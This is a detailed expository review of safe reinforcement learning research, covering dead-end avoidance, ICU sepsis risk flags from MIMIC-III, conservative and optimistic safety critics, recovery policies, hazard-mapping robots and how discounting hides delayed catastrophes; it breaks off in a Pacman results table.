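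The cap protects the agent only partially until the agent has fully learned the values of the dead-ends. If those values have reached only −0.5, the agent can still choose an action that is certain to be fatal with probability up to 0.5. On the bridge, an agent at this limit chooses the fatal action half the time.

Starting all estimates at −1 would make the agent cautious from the first step, but it would then treat every untried action as fatal. Neural networks tend to overestimate values, which here means underestimating risk, and the proof no longer applies when they do. The cap only makes dangerous actions rarer, whereas *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) adds a recovery policy that corrects them.

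### Tests of the secure random walk

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested the method on a bridge game. The agent starts at one end of a row of squares and has to reach the other. Any step off the row begins a fall of random length. They compared the secure random walk with three standard ways of exploring: ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, Boltzmann exploration, which tries actions with higher estimated values more often, and count-based exploration, which favours what the agent has rarely tried.

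The standard methods ran on bridges of length 11, 13 and 15, and could need millions of episodes to reach a reasonable policy. The secure random walk ran on bridges of up to length 25, where it needed fewer than 3,000 episodes. The researchers expect ordinary Q-learning would need tens of millions. These figures measure the speed of learning and don't count falls. A fall ends an episode, so thousands of episodes may well include thousands of falls.

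In another test on the bridge of length 11, the agent followed the secure random walk for a share of the time that ranged from 20% to 100%, and otherwise chose the best-known action. It learned fastest at 100%, probably because the cap does not restrict the best-known action. Before the agent has found any reward, that action may well lead off the bridge.

The bridge game suits the method well because it is small enough for a table of values, every mistake is fatal, and the researchers built it to show the effect that the method addresses. Fatemi and colleagues also compared the secure random walk with standard benchmarks on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that researchers use to test exploration because its rewards are rare. This game is a harder test of the assumptions because the agent sees images instead of numbered squares, so a neural network has to estimate the risk. Fatemi and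 colleagues identify two main challenges in extending the method to deep networks and propose remedies.

### Dead-ends in intensive care

In medicine, nobody may try dangerous treatments to learn what happens. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* therefore keeps the risk estimate but drops the exploration. It trains the estimate on the records of patients with sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Earlier work had tried to learn the best treatment from such records, but those records cover only the treatments doctors gave, so the value of an untried treatment is largely guesswork. The paper pursues the more modest goal of identifying treatments that doctors should avoid.

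Dead-end Discovery uses two undiscounted value functions. The first, Q_D, has a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. This is the same as the exploration problem from the bridge, so −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of death after a given treatment. The second, Q_R, has a reward of +1 for recovery and gives the highest achievable probability of recovery. In a "rescue" state, recovery is certain if the right treatment is chosen at every step, whereas a dead-end leads to death whatever treatments are chosen.

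If every stay ends in either death or recovery and the values are exact, the second function always equals 1 + Q_D, so it adds no information. The researchers use it to catch errors. They train a separate network for each function and raise a confirmed flag only when the outputs of both networks cross their thresholds.

The first test of the method used a small grid called Life-Gate, where an agent has to reach a "life gate" and avoid "death gates". In part of the grid, any move has a 40% chance of pushing the agent to the right, towards danger. In the dead-end area, whatever the agent does, it has a 70% chance of drifting right at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Training stopped before the values had fully settled. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 still separated most dead-ends from the other states, but the values in the top row of the dead-end area were partly wrong, so the method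 missed some dead-ends there. A looser threshold of −0.2 could serve as an early warning.

The hospital data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. The researchers selected 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, with 44 measurements per step, such as blood pressure and heart rate. Each treatment combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), giving 25 possible treatments. A third network summarised each patient's history, including the latest treatment, as a state. The researchers trained the networks on 75% of the patients and reported results for another 20%, of whom 2,660 survived and 282 died.

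Because deaths were rare, each training batch of 64 steps included two extra steps that ended in death. Like the balanced batches in intrinsic fear, this may raise the estimated risk.

### How early the flags appeared

A red flag required an estimate below −0.25 from the first network and below 0.75 from the second. This corresponds to an estimated risk of death of at least 25%, far from the certainty that defines a dead-end. A yellow flag used looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. To judge a patient's state, the researchers used the median value of the 25 treatments instead of the highest, which might be high only because of a gap in the data. The median gives a more stable estimate but departs further from the definition, since a patient is in a dead-end only if every treatment is hopeless.

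The table shows the share of patients whose state had a confirmed red flag at different times before the end of their record. Each row includes only patients whose records go back at least that far.

| Hours before the end | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% |

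The earliest flags came two days, or 12 steps, before death, but they covered only 2.7% of dying patients, at most seven of the 282 who died in the test. One day before death, about one dying patient in ten had a red flag. Four hours before, only 22% had a red flag, and a further 17.6% had a yellow one.

False alarms were rare, but because deaths were also rare, false alarms could still make up a large share of the flags. If about 10% of the patients in each row died, as in the whole group, then roughly two in five of those flagged at 48 hours survived, compared with fewer than one in ten at 24 hours. A doctor would also see more false alarms than any single row shows, because a patient who stays for three days goes through 18 steps and can trigger one at each. Long-lasting flags predicted death more reliably. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours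 at some point, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

Of the patients who died, 89.3% had no flag in their first eight hours, so most did not seem beyond saving when they arrived. A further analysis, meant to find when things went wrong, covered 74 patients who died and 77 who survived, all with records from at least 24 hours before their first flag to 16 hours after it. On average, the estimates for the two groups looked similar before the flag and separated afterwards. The estimates had started to fall four to eight hours before the flag. At that time, the treatments given also had lower estimated values than the five best of the 25 options.

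These 77 survivors also show that a first flag, red or yellow, does not mean a patient has reached a point of no return, since slightly more than half of the flagged patients in this group recovered.

Killian and colleagues published a later version in 2023 that estimates the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average, so a designer can judge a treatment by its worst outcomes. If the risk of death is 10% and the designer looks only at the worst fifth of outcomes, half of those are deaths. The average there is −0.5, well below the red threshold of −0.25, while the ordinary average of −0.1 is still above it. The warning comes earlier, but in theory a looser threshold on the ordinary average would do the same, because with only two possible outcomes and no discounting, the probability of death determines the whole distribution. Any further advantage has to come from better estimates.

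### What hospital records cannot show

The study's conclusion that dead-ends exist in the data is stronger than its evidence. Showing that a patient was in a dead-end requires showing that no treatment could have saved them, but the records contain only the treatments the patient received. The study also describes those treatments coarsely, by the amounts of fluid and vasopressors. A patient who looks hopeless at all 25 combinations of these amounts might still have benefited from an operation or a different antibiotic.

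The same problem affects the finding that 12% of the treatments given to dying patients one day before death were harmful. A treatment counted as harmful if its value fell below the red threshold, but in a very sick patient even the best treatment has a low value. The comparison with better-rated alternatives is more relevant because it holds the patient's state fixed, though it still depends on the networks' predictions for treatments that similar patients may rarely have received.

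Doctors' decisions can also distort the estimate. The values fell at about the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The researchers suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends, but it is equally plausible that doctors gave more because they saw the patients getting worse. Since the state includes the latest treatment, the network can also learn to treat such an increase as a sign of danger, in which case it flags a danger the doctor has already noticed. The researchers argue that the two groups were not inherently different, because their average estimates and standard severity scores were similar before the flag. However, similar averages in 151 selected patients can't rule out differences that the 44 measurements miss.

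A further difficulty is that the data define death as the last recorded point for a patient who did not survive, which may come hours or days before biological death. These deaths include cases in which doctors disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment. In one of the three cases the study describes in detail, the family asked for comfort care only, and the patient died shortly afterwards. If doctors and families tend to stop treatment once a patient reaches a certain condition, the records will show that nobody in that condition survives, even if some would have survived with further treatment. The network would then learn to treat that condition as a dead-end, partly because treatment had been stopped.

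The reported error rates may also be somewhat too low, because the researchers chose their thresholds from histograms of the test patients. They did not try the method at another hospital, ask doctors to assess the treatments it advised against, or check whether it worked equally well for different groups of patients. They warn against denying a patient treatment based on the flags alone, and say that even a red flag does not prove a dead-end.

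## Safety critics: estimating the chance of failure while a robot learns

A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so it can't store a separate cap for every action as the agent on the bridge did. Methods for robots instead use a neural network as a safety critic, and the robot checks each proposed action against the critic's estimate of the chance of failure before it moves. But the critic must learn from the same trials it is supposed to make safe, and its estimates are least accurate at the start, when the robot also behaves worst.

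### Training the critic and screening actions

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains its critic, Q_C, on the same kind of 1-or-0 failure signal that Geibel and Wysotzki used. For each stored step, the critic's target comes from the recursion for long-term risk, with a slight discount, assuming the current policy picks the next action.

The researchers also make the critic overestimate risk on purpose. They adapt conservative Q-learning, a method that makes an agent pessimistic about rewards when its data are limited, and reverse the sign so that it becomes pessimistic about safety. Each update reduces the sum of two parts:

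α × (mean Q_C of recorded actions − mean Q_C of proposed actions) + ½ × (mean squared distance from the target)

The first part pushes estimates up for actions that the current policy proposes, and down for actions that the agent has already taken. If a table held the estimates, one full update would give

Q_C = target + α × (p/d − 1)

where p is the probability that the policy proposes the action and d is the action's share of the records for that state. The experiments used α = 0.5. An action that the policy proposes twice as often as it appears in the records then gets an extra 0.5, while one that it proposes half as often loses 0.25. The estimate is therefore too high on average over the policy's proposals, but it can be too low for a single action.

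Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if Q_C is no higher than a threshold ε. Otherwise it draws again. If 100 draws all fail the test, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate anyway. The threshold depends on how the agent has done recently:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − v)

Here χ is the failure probability per episode that the designer allows, and v is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures. If 3% of the episodes ended in failure, the threshold drops to zero, and no action with any estimated risk can pass. The threshold is also zero at the start, because the algorithm initially sets v equal to χ. In such rounds the threshold makes no difference, and safety depends on whether the critic ranks the hundred candidate actions correctly.

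The critic also influences what the policy learns. Each policy update raises the expected reward minus a weighted risk estimate, so the policy gradually proposes fewer actions that would fail the test. A separate limit keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

### What the bound on failures guarantees

The paper proves that after each policy update, with high probability, the chance of failure in an episode is at most

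χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γm/(1 − γ)²

Here, ζ is the error in measuring the recent failure rate, and it shrinks as the agent collects more data. Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates how much the new policy's actions change the risk. δ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and m is the largest average change in risk that one action from the new policy can cause in any state. A larger overestimate lowers the bound, and larger policy updates raise it.

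In the experiments, γ was 0.99 and δ was 0.01. The only value the paper can guarantee for m in advance is 2, which makes the last term about 2,800, although a probability can't exceed 1. Δ would have to exceed 28 to cancel this term, but the critic's estimates are probabilities, so it can't overstate the difference between two of them by more than 2. The theorem shows which choices make failures rarer, but it guarantees nothing useful for these experiments unless m was far below its worst case.

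The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the test. The agent breaks this assumption when it takes the least risky of 100 rejected actions, which the researchers acknowledge happens early in training. Without this exception, an agent whose critic greatly overestimated risk might never find an acceptable action, and training would stop.

Another theorem shows that if the designer lowers χ over time in proportion to 1/√t, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Training four times as long would then double the upper limit on failures.

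### Results on five simulated tasks

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car each had to navigate a maze with traps. A robot arm had to push a block across a table without toppling it and, in another task, without pushing it out of a marked area. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand. In the mazes, the agent had 25 units of health and lost one for each step in a trap, so it failed only after 25 such steps and could still leave the trap before the last one. In the other tasks, the harm probably follows soon after the bad move. None of the five tasks was designed to test a choice that makes a failure certain long before it happens.

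The conservative critic reduced the rate of failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better rewards. The comparison included constrained policy optimisation and an ensemble of 20 ordinary critics. Both also reached almost zero failures eventually, so the conservative critic's main advantage was reaching that level much earlier. The results are averages over four runs.

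It is less clear how much the deliberate overestimate contributed. Performance was nearly the same with α set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although the formula above would make the adjustment a hundred times larger at 5 than at 0.05. Screening the actions may have mattered more than the size of the overestimate.

A stricter limit χ led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even at χ = 0, which allows no failures, the agent failed quite a few times. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to approximation error. They say that early in training, the network has too little experience to estimate risk accurately, and the theory doesn't account for that error precisely. The average failure rate fell quickly after about 500 episodes.

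Recorded data can supply some of the missing experience. In the car task, the researchers started the agents with 1,000 recorded steps, each labelled to show whether the car was in a trap. All the methods then had fewer failures, and the conservative critic benefited the most. Because the labels mark the traps themselves, the critic learns about the danger well before the car's health runs out. To label a hidden dead-end in the same way, someone would have to know which early states to mark.

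### Whose later behaviour the estimate assumes

Long-term risk depends on the agent's later behaviour, so every critic's estimate depends on an assumption about that behaviour. For the conservative critic, the assumption is that the current policy will choose all later actions without screening. In practice the agent will screen those actions too, so this assumption adds to the overestimate. Srinivasan and colleagues instead assume that the agent will continue to use the critic to screen actions.

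*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* goes further and estimates risk on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as it can. The agent has a task policy, trained to maximise reward, and a recovery policy, trained only to avoid failure. If the critic estimates that the task policy's action is too risky, the recovery policy acts instead. An earlier method, Recovery RL, also switches between two policies, but its critic estimates risk on the assumption that the task policy stays in control. The paper compares Recovery RL to a beginner driver who runs off narrow roads a few times and then never uses them again. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the beginner could keep practising on those roads.

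Suppose the task policy still chooses its path by tossing a coin, and the agent rejects any action with a risk above 0.1. Under the task policy, walking through the gate in front of the junction has a risk of 0.5, so the agent never gets to the junction. Under the recovery policy, which would take the long path, the risk is 0, so the agent can walk through the gate. The recovery policy then steps in only if the agent tries to turn into the short path.

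The paper's proof that this leaves more room to explore follows from the definition. The safest policy has the lowest achievable risk for every action in every state, so any action that passes the test under the task policy's estimate also passes under the recovery policy's, and others may pass too. The security cap uses the same lowest achievable risk. The extra freedom is safe only if the critic's estimate is accurate and the recovery policy can do what the estimate assumes.

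The paper also proves that, in an environment without randomness, an agent that starts in a safe state never enters a dead-end if the estimate is exact and the threshold is low enough for the longest possible delay. Discounting lowers the estimated chance of a distant failure, so longer delays require a lower threshold. For the experiments, the researchers chose thresholds by trial so that the methods they compared were about equally safe.

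### More reward, with some exceptions

The researchers trained the critic and the recovery policy in advance on two million recorded steps. Half came from training an ordinary agent. The other half came from random actions, which they included because the ordinary agent's failures were too similar to one another. They then kept only the last 100 steps before each failure. This makes the data more relevant to safety, but it would remove the action that caused a failure if that action came more than 100 steps earlier.

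The tests used five simulated navigation tasks in which any safety violation ended the episode. The table compares the new method with Recovery RL, which also trained on recorded data first. The violation rates come from 500 test episodes after training.

| Task | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, new method | Violations in training, Recovery RL | Violations in training, new method | Final violation rate, Recovery RL | Final violation rate, new method |
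|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 311 | 119 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 92 | 86 | 0 | 0.018 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 | 0.220 | 0.048 |

The new method earned far more reward than Recovery RL in three of the tasks, which fits the argument that Recovery RL blocks too much. The safety results are less consistent. The new method had more violations during training with the four-legged robot in DoggoGoal1, and its final violation rate in CarGoal1 was about twice as high. An ordinary agent had between 1,642 and 31,450 violations while training on these tasks, but comparing those numbers with the table is misleading because the table leaves out the failures in the recorded data that both methods needed before they could start.

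A second experiment, which added the screening and recovery to ordinary agents after they had finished training, shows more directly how much each method intervenes. In PointGoal1, Recovery RL took control in 55% of steps, compared with 28% for the new method. The new method reduced the violation rate from 0.753 to zero and the reward from 12.6 to 10.6, while Recovery RL reduced them to 0.116 and 5.5. In DoggoGoal1, however, even the new method took control in 78% of steps, so the agent was hardly following its own policy.

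Estimating the risk under the safest policy is also harder. The critic has to predict the result of combining good actions from different recordings, and according to the paper, errors about unfamiliar actions accumulate. The paper's method reduces this problem by training the critic only on actions in the data. If the critic still overestimates what the recovery policy can do, the agent will hand over control too late.

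### When the safety policy takes over too late

In the cart-pole experiment in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, a pretrained safety policy could take over from the policy that steered towards the goal, and every mistake happened because it took over too late. The critics estimated how many steps the safety policy would need to return to a stable region, using the average of the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. The safety policy took over when this estimate exceeded 70 steps or when a failure was predicted to be close. Control returned to the other policy when the estimate fell below 30 steps.

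In 12 runs of 500,000 steps each, the agent made at most 27 mistakes per run. Much of the variation between runs came from the pretraining. With one of the four pretrained safety policies, the agent made no mistakes in any of its three runs, while with the worst policy it made more than 25. All of the mistakes happened while the safety policy was in control. The agent had detected the danger, but too late for the safety policy to avoid a mistake.

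The agent has five critics, each initialised separately. In the failed episode described earlier, which the researchers call typical, the critics' estimates differed greatly before the mistake. Critics usually disagree like this when they have seen few similar examples. The researchers propose using disagreement as another reason to switch. This is plausible, but one episode can't show how often disagreement precedes a failure, or how often it occurs when nothing is wrong.

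Switching earlier is the simplest remedy. With both thresholds set to 30 steps, the agent made no mistakes in any run but reached very few of its goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but made far more mistakes. The best compromise was separate thresholds of 70 and 30, with which the agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an ordinary agent. On a second task with a simulated drone, equal thresholds were the safest, and separate ones made the agent less stable. The right setting therefore depends on the robot, and finding it by experiment can cause failures.

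### What an agent can't learn about places it avoids

Caution makes an agent miss a few goals, and it also keeps wrong risk estimates from being corrected, because the agent collects no evidence about regions it avoids. Suppose the critic overestimates the risk of the gate, and the agent always turns back. The agent never learns that the long path is safe or that the short path is fatal. If the critic assigns the short path a risk of only 0.05, that error also goes uncorrected. If the designer later relaxes the threshold and the agent walks through the gate, it may take the fatal short path.

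As the agent explores, it corrects an estimate that is too low when it tries the action and fails, but an estimate that is too high keeps it from trying the action and discovering the error. The conservative critic may strengthen this effect, because its training pushes up the estimates of proposed actions. When the agent rejects a proposed action, that action doesn't enter the records, so nothing pushes its estimate back down. The exception after 100 draws helps because it lets the agent try some actions that the critic rates as too risky.

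McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the problem in a small maze. The short path to the goal passes a spot where a guard sometimes stands. It costs 2 if the guard is absent and 20 if he is there. The long path always costs 4, and the cost limit is 5. If the guard appears 15% of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is under the limit, so an agent that considers only the average will take it. A risk-averse agent has to keep the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes below 5. The short path costs 20 in those episodes, so the agent should take the long path.

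An established risk-averse method, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), often chose neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little to discover the error. It learned to take the long path in only six of ten runs, and in three of ten when the guard appeared 10% of the time. The rarer guard lowered the average cost of the short path but not the cost of its worst cases.

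### Exploring where the critics disagree

To solve this, McCarthy and colleagues train several critics and use the disagreement between them to guide exploration. Their method, optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), separates two kinds of uncertainty. It stays cautious about uncertainty that comes from the environment, such as whether the guard will be there, because more experience won't remove it. It is optimistic about uncertainty that comes from the agent's lack of experience, which shows up as disagreement between the critics.

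When ORAC explores, it adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement to the expected reward and subtracts a multiple of it from the predicted costs. It then averages the worst part of the resulting cost distribution to still account for bad luck. It shifts the policy's proposed action in the direction that raises the optimistic reward while keeping the optimistic cost low. ORAC gives the cost more weight when it exceeds the limit and less when it is below. The maximum size of the shift falls to zero by the end of training.

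Early in training, when data is missing, the conservative critic tends to rate poorly known actions as more dangerous, while ORAC tends to rate them as more promising. The higher risk estimates prevent some early failures. ORAC's optimism leads the robot to try these actions, which shows whether they are as dangerous as the conservative critic estimated.

In the maze, ORAC learned to take the long path in all ten runs with the 15% guard and in eight of ten with the 10% guard. With the 15% guard, it learned to do so after an average of 230,000 steps, compared with 308,000 for WCSAC, counting each unsuccessful run as 500,000. Agents had become stuck in a corner of the maze in early experiments, so the researchers placed a small reward in one cell to encourage exploration of the long path.

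ORAC's advantage over WCSAC was smaller on larger tasks. McCarthy and colleagues tested both methods on two navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10. When the methods limited the average cost of the worst half of episodes, their rewards in PointGoal1 were almost the same, at 34.2 for ORAC and 33.8 for WCSAC. In PointButton1, ORAC kept that average cost under the limit, at 9.6 compared with 11.9 for WCSAC, but earned slightly less reward. When the methods instead limited the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes, both exceeded the limit in PointButton1, ORAC by more.

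In the last test, an agent controlled the energy use of a building where the power sometimes failed for hours. To keep the temperature comfortable during an outage, it had to store electricity beforehand, when running down the battery still looked harmless. ORAC improved the reward from −1,418 to −1,299 while keeping the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at about 700, below the limit of 720. The share of outage time with an unacceptable temperature fell only modestly, from 70% to 65%.

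These results come from separate evaluations of the policies and don't include the costs incurred during exploration. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. If the optimistic estimate treats a real dead-end as safe, the agent discovers the error only by entering it. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where exceeding a cost limit does no lasting damage, but not when the first mistake would destroy a robot.

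### Adding caution only where the critic is uncertain

Another way to reduce unnecessary caution is to apply the overestimate more selectively. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that a conservative critic can make the estimated cost high almost everywhere. The policy learns from how the estimate changes between neighbouring actions, so if they all look equally dangerous, it gets little information about which way is safer.

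For each recorded step, the method measures how much the critic would change if that step were slightly different. A large change means the critic depends heavily on a single example and is therefore uncertain. The method gives the overestimate more weight at such steps, and doubles that weight if the predicted cost is also above average. It then moves the estimates for the most uncertain steps towards those of nearby steps where the critic is less uncertain.

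This adjustment smooths out random errors, but it adds no new observations. It also assumes that similar states and actions have similar costs, which is false at the entrance to a dead-end. The first step of the short path can look almost the same as the first step of the long one. If the critic's estimates are accurate only for the safe path, the adjustment could make the fatal turn look safe.

Bethell and colleagues compared their critic with a conservative one on six simulated tasks. Their critic had a lower average cost in five tasks and a higher reward in four, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation in the results. The largest improvement was in moving a robot arm to a target, where the reward was 3.9 with their critic and −1.5 with the conservative one, and the cost was 3.2 rather than 3.9.

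The paper's headline reduction in safety violations, about 40%, matches the result in CarButton1, where the new critic's average cost was 6.0, compared with 9.5 for an agent without a safety critic. The conservative critic had a lower cost, 5.6, but earned less reward. All three exceeded the limit of 5. The new critic's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks, though in one of them only barely (5.05).

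The evidence for more informative estimates is stronger. In CarGoal2, the researchers compared each critic's map of predicted costs with the true hazards. The error in how the cost changed from place to place was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary one and 0.10 for the new one. But the conservative critic separated safe areas from unsafe ones most accurately overall, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.08. Its estimates identified dangerous areas but gave the policy less help in leaving them.

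### When a robot has to enter danger to map it

Some robots must enter uncertain places because their job is to find hazards. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues study a robot that maps dangers such as unsafe ground, fire or radiation in *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026). The robot divides the area into cells and estimates the probability that each one contains a hazard. It learns about a cell by entering it and taking an imperfect reading. If a hazard destroys the robot, it can make no further observations, so too little caution also reduces the evidence it collects.

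The robot calculates the risk of a path from two numbers for each cell: b, the estimated probability of a hazard, and ℓ, the probability that the hazard would destroy the robot. The chance of failure along the path is

R = 1 − Π (1 − bℓ)

where the product runs over the different cells on the path. One of the planning rules in the study chooses the most informative path among those with R below a fixed limit. Such a rule can stop exploration altogether. Suppose that every unvisited cell has a 10% chance of containing a hazard, and that a hazard destroys the robot half the time. Entering one new cell then has a risk of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the robot can plan a path through two new cells, but not three. With a limit of 4%, it can't enter any, and because it takes readings only in cells it enters, its estimates for the others never change. The robot stays where it is, even if all the cells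 around it are safe.

A looser limit lets the robot move, but it applies to each planned path separately, so it doesn't limit the risk of the whole mission. In the same example, five paths that each cross two new cells all satisfy the 10% limit, but together they give the robot a 40% chance of being destroyed.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore also study rules that weigh risk against information instead of imposing a fixed limit. Their main rule scores each path as its expected information minus η times a weighted version of R. The factor η sets how much information the robot must gain to justify a given risk. Suppose one path offers 2 units of information at a 30% risk and another offers 1.2 units at a 10% risk. If R is left unweighted, the robot prefers the riskier path when η is below 4 and the safer one when η is above 4. A high enough η can still keep the robot out of every new cell,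 but the robot accepts more risk for cells that offer more information.

The weighting changes how much small risks count when the robot chooses a path. It replaces a probability p with exp(−(−ln p)^a), where the designer chooses a. At a = 1, the probability stays the same. At a = 0.5, a 1% chance of failure counts as about 12%, which makes the robot more careful about rare disasters. The weighting does not change the estimates of where the hazards are.

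In simulated grid worlds, planning only for information remained an effective way to gather it, but rules that included risk could reduce the number of robots lost and so allow more observations later. In the model, however, a hazard destroys a robot immediately, in the cell where the robot encounters it. If radiation damaged a robot in one cell and the robot broke down twenty cells later, the same formula would assign no risk to the cell with the radiation unless the robot already had information about how the damage developed.

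## How far ahead a risk estimate must look

A risk estimate must cover at least the next twenty steps to include radiation damage that disables a robot twenty cells later. Designers can set this distance with a fixed risk horizon or a discount factor. A fixed horizon counts every catastrophe within a set number of steps and excludes all later ones. A discount factor has no cut-off, but it gives a catastrophe less weight with each step of delay, until a small reward is enough to outweigh it.

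### How discounting hides a catastrophe

At the junction, the short path pays +1 at once and −10 ten steps later, while the long path pays +2 after ten steps. With a discount factor of γ, the short path is worth 1 − 10γ¹⁰ and the long path 2γ¹⁰:

| Discount factor | Short path | Long path | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −8.04 | 1.81 | the long path |
| 0.9 | −2.49 | 0.70 | the long path |
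| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.06 | the catastrophe |

The two values are equal at a discount factor of about 0.78. Below that, the agent chooses the catastrophe even if it has learned both values perfectly, so more training can't correct the mistake. A longer delay has the same effect as a lower discount factor. If both paths took 24 steps instead of ten, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would also choose the catastrophe. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would do so if both paths took 248 steps or more.

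Discounting also distorts risk estimates that are kept separate from reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* proves that, in an environment without randomness, the discounted risk of a dead-end is at least γ^(H−1) if failure always follows within H steps. For H = 50, the estimated risk of a certain catastrophe can therefore be as low as 0.006 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, compared with 0.61 when it is 0.99. With an estimate of 0.006, an agent that accepts any estimated risk below 1% would enter the dead-end. The paper's proof sets the limit at γ^H, about 0.005 for γ = 0.9, which keeps the agent out. But in a random environment, the same limit would also forbid every action with a 1% chance of an immediate crash, however useful.

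A discounted risk estimate doesn't separate how likely a catastrophe is from how soon it comes. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) propose one such estimate in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. If the agent learns only whether each state is safe or unsafe, their measure equals the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. At a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.35 could mean a certain violation ten steps away or a 39% chance of one at the next step.

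Hao and colleagues also prove that if neither the environment nor the policy is random, the exact discounted value is zero only when no violation ever follows. A neural network's estimates are not exact, though, so in practice the researchers draw the boundary of the safe region at a small positive value. If that value were 0.01, states 44 or more steps from a violation would be classed as safe at a discount factor of 0.9, as would states 459 or more steps away at 0.99. In an emergency-braking problem, the learned boundary followed the true one over most of the states, but braking involves only a short delay.

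### How large a penalty must be

A designer could keep the discount factor and increase the penalty instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas and Luo, 2022) takes this approach. Its agent learns a model of its surroundings, uses it to look a short way ahead, and receives a heavy penalty for unsafe trajectories. The size of the penalty comes from a theoretical result that holds only if the delay before failure has some limit. The dead-ends paper similarly assumes that every path from a dead-end ends in failure within a fixed number of steps, H.

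The size follows from comparing the best case after a fatal action with the worst case after a safe one. Suppose that all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that after a failure the agent receives −C at every step forever. At best, the fatal action lets the agent collect r_max for H steps before the penalties begin. At worst, the safe action leads to r_min at every step. After discounting, the safe action is still worth more if

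r_min > (1 − γ^H) r_max − γ^H C

which means that

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Receiving −C forever has the same discounted value as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that single penalty must exceed the following amounts:

| Delay H | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 19 | 11 |
| 50 steps | 1,930 | 65 |
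| 100 steps | 376,000 | 173 |

At the junction, an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 would choose the long path only if the penalty were more than 33 instead of 10.

Very large penalties can make an agent too cautious when outcomes are random. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with rewards of at most 1 has a maximum return of 10. With a penalty of 1,930, a 0.52% chance of an immediate crash lowers its expected return by 10, so it would give up all possible reward to avoid that chance. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for the same delay is only 65, and the same chance of a crash lowers the expected return by 0.34, out of a maximum of 100. Raising the discount factor therefore handles a long delay with much less unnecessary caution, as long as the agent can still learn the values accurately.

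Thomas and Luo's algorithm earned competitive rewards with fewer safety violations in several continuous control tasks. They designed it for problems where the agent can avoid unsafe states by planning a short time ahead. If a dead end takes longer to cause a failure than the designer assumed, the algorithm's formula sets the penalty too low.

### Two steps or three

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the risk horizon of their method. Their agent estimates the probability that an action leads to each next state by counting how often it has done so. It can also see which states within a few steps are unsafe. From these estimates and observations, it calculates the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next m steps, assuming it chooses the safest-looking actions after the first one.

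The estimate is undiscounted, so a catastrophe counts fully if it happens by the last step of the horizon and not at all if it happens later. The turn at the junction leads to a crash on the eleventh step, counting the turn as the first. The estimated risk of the turn is therefore 0 for horizons of up to ten steps and 1 for longer ones.

Because early estimates rest on few observations, the agent adds a margin for its own uncertainty:

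Φ = mean risk + √(V × C / (1 − C))

Here V is the variance of the agent's belief about the risk, and C is the confidence it requires. Suppose the mean is 0.1 and V is 0.01. Then Φ is 0.4 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 50%. With a limit of 0.33, the agent would reject the action at first and allow it later, because the required confidence falls each time the agent returns to the state. Q-learning then chooses among the allowed actions. If no action passes, the agent takes one with the lowest mean risk.

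Mitta and colleagues compared horizons of two and three steps in a small version of Pacman, where the agent has to collect two pieces of food without meeting a ghost. The limit was 0.33 in both cases. Training stopped when more than 75% of all episodes so far had succeeded, or after 1,500 episodes.

| Agent | Episodes | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step horizon | 311 | 234 | 77 |
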